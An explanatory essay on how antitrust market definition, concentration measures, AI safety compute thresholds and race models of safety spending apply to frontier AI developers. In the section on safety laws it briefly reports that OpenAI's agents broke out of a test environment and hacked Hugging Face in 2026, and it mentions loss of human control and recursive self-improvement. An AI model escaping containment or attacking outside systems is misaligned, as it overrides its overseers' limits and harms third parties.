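# Competition policy and AI safety oversight that relies on few developers

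## What competition authorities and AI safety regulators each want

Competition policy, which Americans call antitrust, consists of laws and enforcement against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. AI safety oversight, which is much newer, consists of the rules, tests and inspections governments use to try to keep advanced AI models from causing serious harm. Both now apply to the same handful of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. Competition authorities want more of these companies, competing harder. Some AI safety proponents want few of them, or want them to coordinate, because they seem easier to monitor and less driven to race that way. A measure that serves one goal may therefore hinder the other.

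### What competition policy protects

Competition law exists to curb market power, which Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe as control of a whole market by one firm or a few. Such firms can raise prices or let quality slip without losing their customers, and they can impose worse terms on workers and suppliers. The law therefore protects low prices, good quality, a choice of suppliers and continued innovation. Innovation may conflict with low prices, because some profit above the competitive level may be what pays for invention. Patents are based on this reasoning, and Goldstein and Salib use it to argue that a little market power among AI developers might be good.

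Competition authorities have three tools. Merger control lets them review an acquisition and block it or attach conditions. Rules on agreements forbid competitors to fix prices, share out customers or limit output together. Lawyers call deals between competitors at the same level of the supply chain horizontal agreements. Rules on dominant firms forbid a powerful company to shut rivals out, for instance by making customers take a second product to get the one they want. A firm doesn't break these rules just by being large or by winning its market with a better product. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforce the rules in the United States, the European Commission is the main enforcer in the European Union, and the Competition and Markets Authority enforces them in the United Kingdom.

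In September 2025 Gail Slater, the head of the Antitrust Division, applied these aims to AI in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*. According to the Dallas Express, she wanted antitrust to give startups fair conditions, preserve consumer choice and target specific anticompetitive conduct, without broad regulation of the industry. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) lists more concrete worries among regulators on both sides of the Atlantic: lock-in to closed software, the enormous capital needed for data centres and advanced chips, a few platforms' control of distribution, high switching costs and the temptation to tie products together.

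### What safety oversight tries to prevent

The harms at issue include malfunction, deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that experts also warn of human extinction. In late 2026, much of the fear was about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor on its own. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development, and note that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027.

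A safety regulator wants to have models tested, to know what goes on inside the laboratories, and to be able to stop a release. Three proposals in the US Congress would provide much of this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already places duties on the makers of general-purpose models and uses a compute threshold (a number of training operations) to identify the largest models. Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests frontier models.

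Such a regime does not require developers to be few. The preference for few rests partly on incentives. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier paper by the same pair, suggests that rivals under pressure may deploy sooner and invest less in safety research, while producers in a concentrated market may take more account of accidents and misuse. The preference also rests partly on workload, since an inspector can know each of three laboratories better than each of thirty. But the 2023 paper identifies dangers in concentration too. If much of the economy runs on one model, a single fault can spread everywhere, and a dominant firm has more means to capture its regulator. The paper presents these incentives and dangers as possibilities and does not settle which weigh more.

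### The supply chain and its leading firms

Frontier AI has a four-level supply chain. Chips are the bottom level. Korinek and Vipra cite an early-2024 estimate that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and several steps in chipmaking each have their own near-monopolist. Google designs a rival chip, the Tensor Processing Unit. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power, or "compute". Developers use that compute to train and run foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many purposes. The top level is applications, including chatbots, office software and, increasingly, personal agents that carry out errands for users. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) fears a monopoly or oligopoly at this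 level.

The usual list of frontier AI developers in December 2026 has four companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which merged with SpaceX (TMTPost, *四位掌权者，四种命运*). But Goldstein and Salib wrote of three players, "maybe three and a half", and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, saw a race between only Anthropic and OpenAI by late November. Parekh put annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and valued each company at roughly $1.2 trillion. Developers such as Meta and China's DeepSeek and Qwen are some months behind the leaders. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

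Investments connect companies at different levels. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and both Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Competition authorities have since examined these partnerships. All four frontier developers also have American owners, so the European Commission and the British authority are mostly judging companies based abroad.

### Why scale favours few firms, and why followers catch up

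Training a model costs far more than answering one more question with it. Suppose training costs F and each unit of use costs c. A developer that serves q units has an average cost of F/q + c, which falls as q grows. One developer serving the whole demand Q would spend F + cQ, while two developers that each train a model and split the customers would spend 2F + cQ in total. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can always supply the market more cheaply than two or more could. For two firms, this means C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is one firm's cost of supplying Q units and Q₁ + Q₂ = Q.

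The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI fits this description, and Vipra and Korinek found "a strong tendency towards market concentration" in 2023. In a follow-up paper, they add that spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year. As the required investment rises, a market of a given size has room for fewer companies. But the market is growing too, and they decline to say whether it or the spending will grow faster. They had reason to be careful, since their first draft, in September 2023, described a market that OpenAI led by a wide margin, and fourteen months later 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4.

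Goldstein and Salib deny outright that there is a natural monopoly. They first compare F, the fixed cost, with the size of the market. GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train, by estimates they call speculative, compared with perhaps $5 billion to run OpenAI's models for its users and more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. A fixed cost of that size need not keep a competitor out.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that whoever trains the best model can charge monopoly prices only for the few months before a fast follower releases a cheap model that is nearly as good. According to researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves about every eight months, so it falls to an eighth in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and in late 2024 DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million. Critics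 object that DeepSeek's figure omits the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure omits research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a developer with far less compute can still come close to the leader.

Researchers also disagree about network effects, the tendency of a product to gain value as more people use it. Narechania expects users to generate data that improves the model, which then draws more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that since late 2024 progress has depended more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on hard problems in virtual environments that engineers build. Korinek and Vipra also consider network effects much weaker in AI than in social media, though Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, finds them at every level of the AI supply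 chain.

The argument against natural monopoly is persuasive for models a few months behind the frontier but much weaker for the frontier itself. On the simple cost formula, a second developer always adds the fixed cost F to the total, however large the market. If F is small, the duplication is affordable, but the market still meets the definition of a natural monopoly. F is also larger than the essay's figure of $1 billion. Published training costs usually cover only the final training run, as Korinek and Vipra point out, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must pay again for each new model. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed to buy compute worth about eleven times their current yearly revenue. Part of that compute will serve customers, and the spending is spread over years, but few entrants could commit to anything like it.

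Recursive self-improvement also affects this dispute. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a laboratory with better internal models builds the next one sooner. If AI is now speeding up the leaders' research, a follower that stays six months behind can still fall further back in capability, because each six months contains more progress. A financial crash might also reduce the number of developers. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could then absorb their rivals.

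The most likely market has a few firms at the frontier and many others some months behind. Those others hold prices down wherever customers will accept a model that was the best half a year ago. Because they are close behind, a dangerous capability may also soon spread beyond the three or four firms that a safety regulator knows well.

### Three meanings of "concentration"

In antitrust, concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Authorities measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. In arguments about AI, the term covers three situations that call for different remedies.

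A market may have few independent developers because others failed, merged or never entered. It may have several developers that coordinate by agreeing on what to release or how fast to advance, which a count of firms or market shares does not detect. Or one company may control several levels of the supply chain, which economists call vertical integration. Google is the clearest example, with its own chips, cloud, models and applications. Integration can lower prices, because one firm adds one profit margin where a chain of firms would add several. It can also let the owner of a scarce input withhold it from competitors.

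Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, shows how the meanings come apart. Thriving open models would make customers less dependent on a few developers. Yet ten civil society organisations fear, as Bologa reports, that Nvidia would steer those models towards its own chips, so that dependence would only move from one level to another. Other measures have similarly mixed effects:

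| Measure | Independent developers | Coordination between rivals | Control of several levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frontier developers merge | Fewer | Easier among those that remain | Little change |
| Rivals agree to slow development | Same number | More | Little change |
| A cloud company starts to train its own frontier models | More | Little change | More |
| A law bars cloud companies from owning developers | Perhaps fewer, if developers lose funding | Little change | Less |

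Anyone who praises or attacks a measure for its effect on "concentration" should have to say which column is meant.

### Where the two goals collide

In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A safety regulator might welcome such an agreement because it provides more time, but to a competition lawyer it looks like rivals limiting what they offer customers.

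Openness can help competition at the expense of safety. Korinek and Vipra consider requiring the leading developers to share research results and encouraging open-source models, to keep the leaders from extending their advantage. Both measures would help new entrants, but they could also give more people access to dangerous capabilities, and no one can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. They accept that open release would no longer be feasible if models posed severe risks, and that safety might then have to take priority over competition.

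The European Commission has expressed both views. In September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring the leading US laboratories together to discuss risks, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). The same month, Law360 ran the headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

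Someone who has to judge a measure that touches both goals must decide:

1. Which firms does it cover, given that an antitrust market and a safety threshold may pick out different ones?
2. Does rivalry among those firms raise or lower what they spend on safety, and how good is the evidence?
3. Would fewer developers really be easier to oversee?
4. When should an authority stop a merger, an investment or a partnership?
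5. Which agreements between rivals in the name of safety are lawful, and does any of them need an exemption from antitrust law?
6. Should the law separate chips, cloud and model development, or require the firms at each level to give rivals access?
7. Can a new firm afford to meet the safety rules?

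## Deciding which firms count: antitrust markets and safety thresholds

Before a competition authority can call a developer dominant, it must decide what the developer sells and which other firms sell close substitutes. It does this by studying customers. A safety regulator needs a law that identifies the developers it may inspect, and legislators have mostly identified them by the number of operations used to train their models. These methods produce different lists of firms, so a measure that relies on the wrong list can miss the firms it was meant to cover.

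### How an authority finds the edge of a market

The relevant market is the set of products and places within which substitutes restrain a firm's prices and quality. American, European and British authorities look for its edge with a thought experiment called the hypothetical monopolist test:

1. Take one product, say a paid chat assistant, and imagine that a single company owned every seller of it.
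2. Suppose that company raised the price by a small amount, usually 5 percent, and kept it there for about a year.
3. Estimate how many customers would leave and what they would use instead.
4. If the rise would lose money, add the product that most of the departing customers chose, and start again.
5. If the rise would pay, stop. The products now inside the imaginary company are the market. Then do the same for geography.

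The profit margin determines how many customers a company can lose before the price rise becomes unprofitable. Let m be the margin as a share of the original price, t the price rise as a fraction, and L the share of customers who leave. Profit stays the same when (m + t)(1 − L) = m, so the break-even loss is L = t/(m + t). In a hypothetical example, a subscription costs $20 and computing costs $8 per subscriber. The margin is then 0.6, and a 5 percent price rise is unprofitable if more than about 7.7 percent of subscribers leave. If computing costs $16, the margin is 0.2, and the company can lose up to 20 percent of subscribers without reducing its profit. A service that is expensive to run can therefore be a market of its own even if a fair number of customers would leave.

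Many people pay nothing for their assistant, so authorities can't test the market by imagining a 5 percent price rise. For free products they imagine a small, lasting fall in quality instead. The European Commission's 2024 notice on market definition describes this version of the test, and the US guidelines allow for any worsening of terms. An assistant could get worse by allowing fewer messages a day, answering more slowly, showing more advertising or quietly using a smaller model. There is no agreed measure of a 5 percent fall in quality, so officials rely on surveys, internal documents and records of what users did when limits changed.

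The test can also mislead when the current price is already above the competitive level. A monopolist raises its price until any further rise would drive customers away, so even poor substitutes then look like good ones. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that DuPont's cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. In a case about existing dominance, the authority should start from an estimate of the competitive price rather than the current price.

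Suppliers can switch products, just as buyers can. If a company that makes something else could start selling the product quickly and cheaply, that possibility holds prices down. The European Commission may widen the market to include such suppliers. The US agencies define the market by buyers' choices alone, then count firms likely to enter quickly as participants.

### Applying the test to three AI products

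If every paid chat assistant went from $20 to $21 a month, some subscribers would switch to a free version, so free and paid assistants probably belong in the same market. Others might make do with a search engine that writes its own answers, or with the assistant in their office software. Search is a fair replacement for looking up facts but a poor one for writing a program. On the supply side, a company with a good model can build an app in weeks, but it may take years for people to use it regularly.

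Businesses usually buy access to a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection between their software and the developer's computers, and pay by the token, which is a fragment of text. A programmer can redirect the software to another supplier with a few lines of code, but the business must also retest its instructions to the model and get the new supplier past its security staff. If every closed-model developer raised prices by 5 percent, some routine work, such as sorting customer emails, would move to cheaper models that are some months old, but work that only the best models do well would stay. If sellers can identify the customers with no alternative and charge them more, the US guidelines allow a separate market for that group. There may therefore be a narrow market for frontier access within a broad one for model access, and the narrow market's boundary would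 move each time a trailing developer caught up.

Open-weight models are harder to assign to a market. The model costs nothing, but the user needs chips, electricity and staff to run it. A bank with its own data centre can replace a closed model this way, but most laptop owners can't. A cloud company can also run the same open model for paying customers, which makes its service much like any other API. Hosted open models therefore belong in the same market as other API sales, while models that users run themselves restrain prices only for customers with the hardware. An authority will also struggle to give these self-run models a market share, because they bring in no revenue and download counts do not measure use.

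These judgements are based on the nature of the products. A real case would need evidence of how customers responded to actual changes in price and quality.

### What the boundary does to the numbers

The market shares in this example are invented. In a narrow market for frontier access only, four firms hold 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200. In a broad market that also includes older and open-weight models, four firms hold 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent and six more hold 5 percent each, so the HHI is 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 + (6 × 25) = 1,500.

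The US merger guidelines date from December 2023, and the agencies kept them in 2025 after the change of administration. Under the guidelines, a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

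When two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. If the two smallest firms in the narrow market merge, the index rises from 4,200 to 4,400 and the presumption applies. If the same two firms hold 10 and 5 percent of the broad market, the index there rises from 1,500 to 1,600 and no presumption applies. Under the European Commission's 2004 guidelines, which it began to revise in 2025, concern is unlikely if an index between 1,000 and 2,000 rises by less than 250, or if one above 2,000 rises by less than 150. The merger meets these limits in the broad market but not in the narrow one. Britain's 2021 guidelines set no such cut-off.

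### The market in *Bryant v. Microsoft*

In October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025), from the law firm Bathaee Dunne, alleges that Microsoft used an exclusive cloud contract to limit OpenAI's computing power while preparing a rival product, Copilot. To win, the plaintiffs must show that Microsoft and OpenAI compete in the same market.

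The plaintiffs plead a US "Consumer Generative AI Market", made up of AI models that people query over the internet through an app or website. Instead of using the price-rise test, they rely on practical signs that US courts have accepted since *Brown Shoe*, a 1962 Supreme Court case. For instance, the press and market researchers treat chatbots as a separate category, and the products have distinct prices and customers and need large arrays of specialised chips. The plaintiffs exclude open-source models that people run on their own computers because, they say, most people lack the hardware, and such models are slow and take in too little text at once.

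The plaintiffs give two sets of market shares from the summer of 2025:

| Product | July estimate (%) | August estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.65 | 60.4 |
| Perplexity | 8.03 | 6.5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4.59 | 14.1 |
| Google Gemini | 2.19 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.63 | 0.4 |
| Claude | 0.91 | 3.5 |
| Grok | not listed | 0.6 |
| HHI as pleaded | 6,916.59 | 4,084.24 |

The July shares actually give an index of about 6,925, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion because both figures are far above 1,800. The disagreement between the columns is more troubling, since Gemini's share is six times larger in one than in the other. Neither column measures revenue. The July column comes from Statcounter, which counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites, so it may miss people who use an assistant to write or program.

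The geographic market also has a weak point. Bathaee Dunne limit it to the United States, partly because distant data centres respond slowly, and say that products hosted abroad do not compete with American ones. Yet they also count DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as a competitor and blame Microsoft's contract for OpenAI's failure to match DeepSeek's prices.

Prices make the market harder to define. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's token prices were 136 to 200 times those of its competitors in early 2025. If customers stayed with OpenAI at that multiple, the rival products may not have been close substitutes, and the true market would be narrower than the one pleaded. Alternatively, token prices, which software developers pay, may be a poor guide to what subscribers get for a flat $20 a month. The plaintiffs favour a version of this second explanation. They say the subscription price barely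 moved, so the harm came as delayed models, slower answers and limits on image generation. A court that accepts this claim about quality will need some way to quantify the harm from worse service.

### Gatekeepers and strategic market status

Two European laws let officials impose ongoing duties on large digital companies without first proving an antitrust violation. Each law applies to a list of firms, and neither list ranks AI developers.

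Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and also runs a listed service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The listed services include search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not foundation models. A chat assistant might qualify as a virtual assistant or a search engine, but its maker would not become a gatekeeper just by having the best model. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below these thresholds, and in November 2025 it opened investigations into whether to do so for the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft.

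Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can give a company strategic market status in a specific digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, a position of strategic significance, and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. In October 2025 the authority gave this status to Google in general search and to both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search decision covered Google's AI-written summaries but did not, at that time, include its Gemini chat assistant.

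### How safety laws choose developers

Most safety laws start with a compute threshold. A count of operations is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has generally meant a more capable model. It also spares small developers from paying for a test just to learn whether the law covers them.

| Rule | Which models | Which developers |
|---|---|---|
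| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add models on other grounds | Any provider of such a model in the EU, whatever its revenue |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | All who train one; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, with the same $500 million line after amendment |
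| Developers' own safety frameworks | Models that reach a dangerous capability named in advance | The developer that wrote the framework |

The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a smaller model based on its capabilities or reach, for example because at least 10,000 business users in the EU have access to it.

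California's SB 53 has two tiers. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must report serious incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and assess the risks of using its models internally. New York's legislature first based the RAISE Act on spending of more than $100 million on training compute, then accepted amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has since passed a frontier law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. Britain has no statutory threshold.

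The law does not cover every incident at a developer that crosses the compute threshold. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in 2026, California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reporting threshold concerns the severity of an incident, so lowering the compute threshold would not have changed the result.

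A capability threshold is closer to what the public fears than a compute threshold is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, describes frameworks in which a developer names an intolerable capability in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To check for it, testers may ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. But these tests require a finished model, they are expensive, and a weak tester may miss what a skilled attacker would find. A legislature can combine the two methods by using compute to decide who must test and the test results to decide which duties follow.

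### Kaplan's figures and the limits of counting operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, repeated the point on social media and added that people tend to overestimate the company's training compute.

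McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 counts that later training too, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total is not a "frontier model" in California, however capable it is.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the law's threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to exceed it. But releasing a smaller model does not necessarily trigger the public report that the law requires for a frontier model. The missing report would be a loss because the law works largely through disclosure. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own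 safety practices and relies on them to publish evidence that later policy can build on.

The gap will grow if the threshold stays fixed. Epoch AI estimates that training costs halve every eight months. If all of that saving comes from using fewer training operations, a model as capable as one trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, would need only about 2.7 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. At that rate, the required compute falls tenfold in a little over two years. backslashN concludes that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous work. Nesov is less sure, because he roughly guesses that matching Anthropic's strongest released models would still take 10²⁶ operations or more. If so, the threshold might still cover the models that matter most.

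Lowering the threshold creates other problems. A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would set it at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and feared that the costs would favor better-funded laboratories. By Kaplan's figures four days later, most of one leading laboratory's models were at less than a tenth of the level Sacks had assumed, so the proposed threshold is closer to the frontier than he thought. His concern about smaller companies still holds, because more of them will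 pass 10²⁵ as chips get cheaper.

Any fixed threshold will soon become outdated, because dangerous models can fall below it as algorithms improve, and ordinary models can exceed it as budgets grow. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. A legislature could also consider a developer's annual spending on AI research, which is harder to reduce with better algorithms. California may come to rely less on thresholds. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for baseline standards covering all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement regardless of a firm's size.

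### Where the lists disagree

| | Antitrust market | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What officials need to know | What buyers can switch to | What a model can do |
| What they examine | Prices, switching, market shares | Training operations, test results, sometimes revenue |
| What they classify | A product in a place | A model and its developer |
| Effect of a new rival | Lowers the other firms' shares | Leaves the other firms' status unchanged |
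| An unreleased model | No sales and no share | May count from the start of training |

A company can be powerful without training frontier models. Apple decides which assistant comes built into an iPhone, and British officials have found that it has entrenched power in mobile platforms. Yet in January 2026 Apple agreed to base Siri on Google's Gemini models. An antitrust authority has good reason to watch Apple's choice of partner, but a safety regulator would learn more from Google because it trains the models.

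Developers near the frontier can also have small market shares, as Anthropic and xAI did in US consumer chat in mid-2025. The *Bryant* figures put Claude's share between 0.9 and 3.5 percent and Grok's below 1 percent. Neither company could have raised its consumer prices much without losing customers. By November 2026 Anthropic's total revenue exceeded OpenAI's, so the same company may have little power over consumers and a good deal over businesses. Lawyers would have to show that power separately in each market.

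Unreleased models are the hardest to fit into antitrust analysis. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. These models have no sales, so they don't count toward current market shares, though merger officials can treat them as a sign of future competition.

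A laboratory with only an internal model and no revenue might have few duties in the EU, where they apply mainly once a developer puts a model on the European market. In California, it would be a frontier developer as soon as it began a large enough training run. But without revenue or a rich affiliate, it would not have to assess the risks of internal use, which is the duty most relevant to it. The $500 million revenue threshold is a proxy for whether a developer can afford to comply, but an investor-funded laboratory may have plenty of money and no sales.

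### Borrowing one definition for the other purpose

If a legislature had applied its safety tests only to firms with more than 30 percent of a market, the tests would have covered only OpenAI in mid-2025, on either set of *Bryant* shares. Google, Anthropic and xAI could have released models without passing the tests. Such a law would also weaken as competition improved. If OpenAI's customers had spread out evenly among five rivals, no firm would have passed 30 percent and the tests would have applied to nobody, even though more companies would have had capable models.

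Safety thresholds also fail as market definitions. If an authority defined a market by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, though they compete with ChatGPT for the same customers. Buyers don't know or care how many operations went into a model. Leaving out the followers would exaggerate the leaders' shares, making a merger between two leaders look worse than it is. It would also hide the harm when a leader bought a follower, because the follower would have no market share and the acquisition would not change the concentration index.

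Safety rules can sensibly borrow some market measures. The EU counts business users when assessing systemic risk because a fault in a widely used model reaches more people. Revenue is a fair way to decide which firms can afford an expensive duty. Legislatures have a safety reason to use both figures and would err only by treating either as proof that a model is dangerous or harmless.

Separate competition and safety lists can coexist, as they already do in the EU. Alphabet is a gatekeeper because of services such as Google Search and Android, and it has separate duties under the AI Act because of Gemini. Neither designation depends on the other, so the Commission can change one without reopening both. Alphabet has to do some duplicate paperwork as a result, and officials have to notice when a duty from one list affects the purpose of the other, as when an order to open a service to rivals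 would also give them a dangerous model. A measure that serves both goals should therefore have two triggers, with a clear rule for firms that meet only one.

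## Working out what rivalry does to safety spending: the models

Once a regulator knows which firms a measure covers, it must predict how having more or fewer rivals will change their safety investment. Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power a developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the chance that its models cause serious harm. Economists study this with small mathematical games. They write down what each firm gains from each choice, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. The results conflict, largely because some games assume that safety slows a developer down and others assume that customers will pay for it.

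### The race to build the first AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

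µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, teams usually differ in skill by more than any of them could gain by dropping precautions. The model also includes enmity, e. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

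Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it about an s − Δ chance of a good outcome. If it holds back, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s − Δ = s(1 − e), so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. Adding teams lowers the leader's safety because it shrinks the average lead, which is µ/(n + 1) for n teams.

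If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), again up to 1. If a team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones take care. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
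| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues favour trust-building and joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include an arrangement for sharing the winner's prize.

More teams usually raise the risk, but there are exceptions. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk stays at zero as long as n is no larger than µ/e. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can lower the risk up to a point, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is lowest with four teams, at 1.25 percent, and rises to 10 percent with nine. By the same formula, a third team also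 lowers the risk whenever enmity is very low, with e below 1/7. When everyone's capability is public, an extra team always adds risk. Frontier developers are probably closest to this last case because they can try out one another's released models, although their internal models stay hidden.

### Author's own example: safety that costs speed

A simpler game isolates the effect of the number of firms. Suppose n equally able firms each choose a safety level s, the probability that their product is safe. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to its haste, h = 1 − s, and it earns 1 if it wins with a safe product and 0 otherwise. If its rivals' haste adds up to H, its expected payoff is (1 − h) × h/(h + H).

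1. A little more haste raises the chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/h − 1/(h + H).
2. It lowers the chance that the product is safe at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − h).
3. At the best choice the two rates are equal. Identical firms choose the same h, so h + H = nh, and the condition becomes (n − 1)/(nh) = 1/(1 − h).
4. Solving this gives h = (n − 1)/(2n − 1), so s = n/(2n − 1).

A single firm wins whatever it does and chooses full safety. Two firms choose 0.67, three choose 0.60 and four choose 0.57, and safety never falls below one half however many firms join. Adding the second firm accounts for more than three-quarters of the safety lost between one firm and four. A merger from four firms to three would raise safety by only 0.03. This reasoning therefore supports a monopoly, or a rule that binds every firm, much more strongly than it supports having three developers instead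 of four.

### Race models from 2026

Adding a second firm also causes most of the harm in the much more detailed model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, and a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

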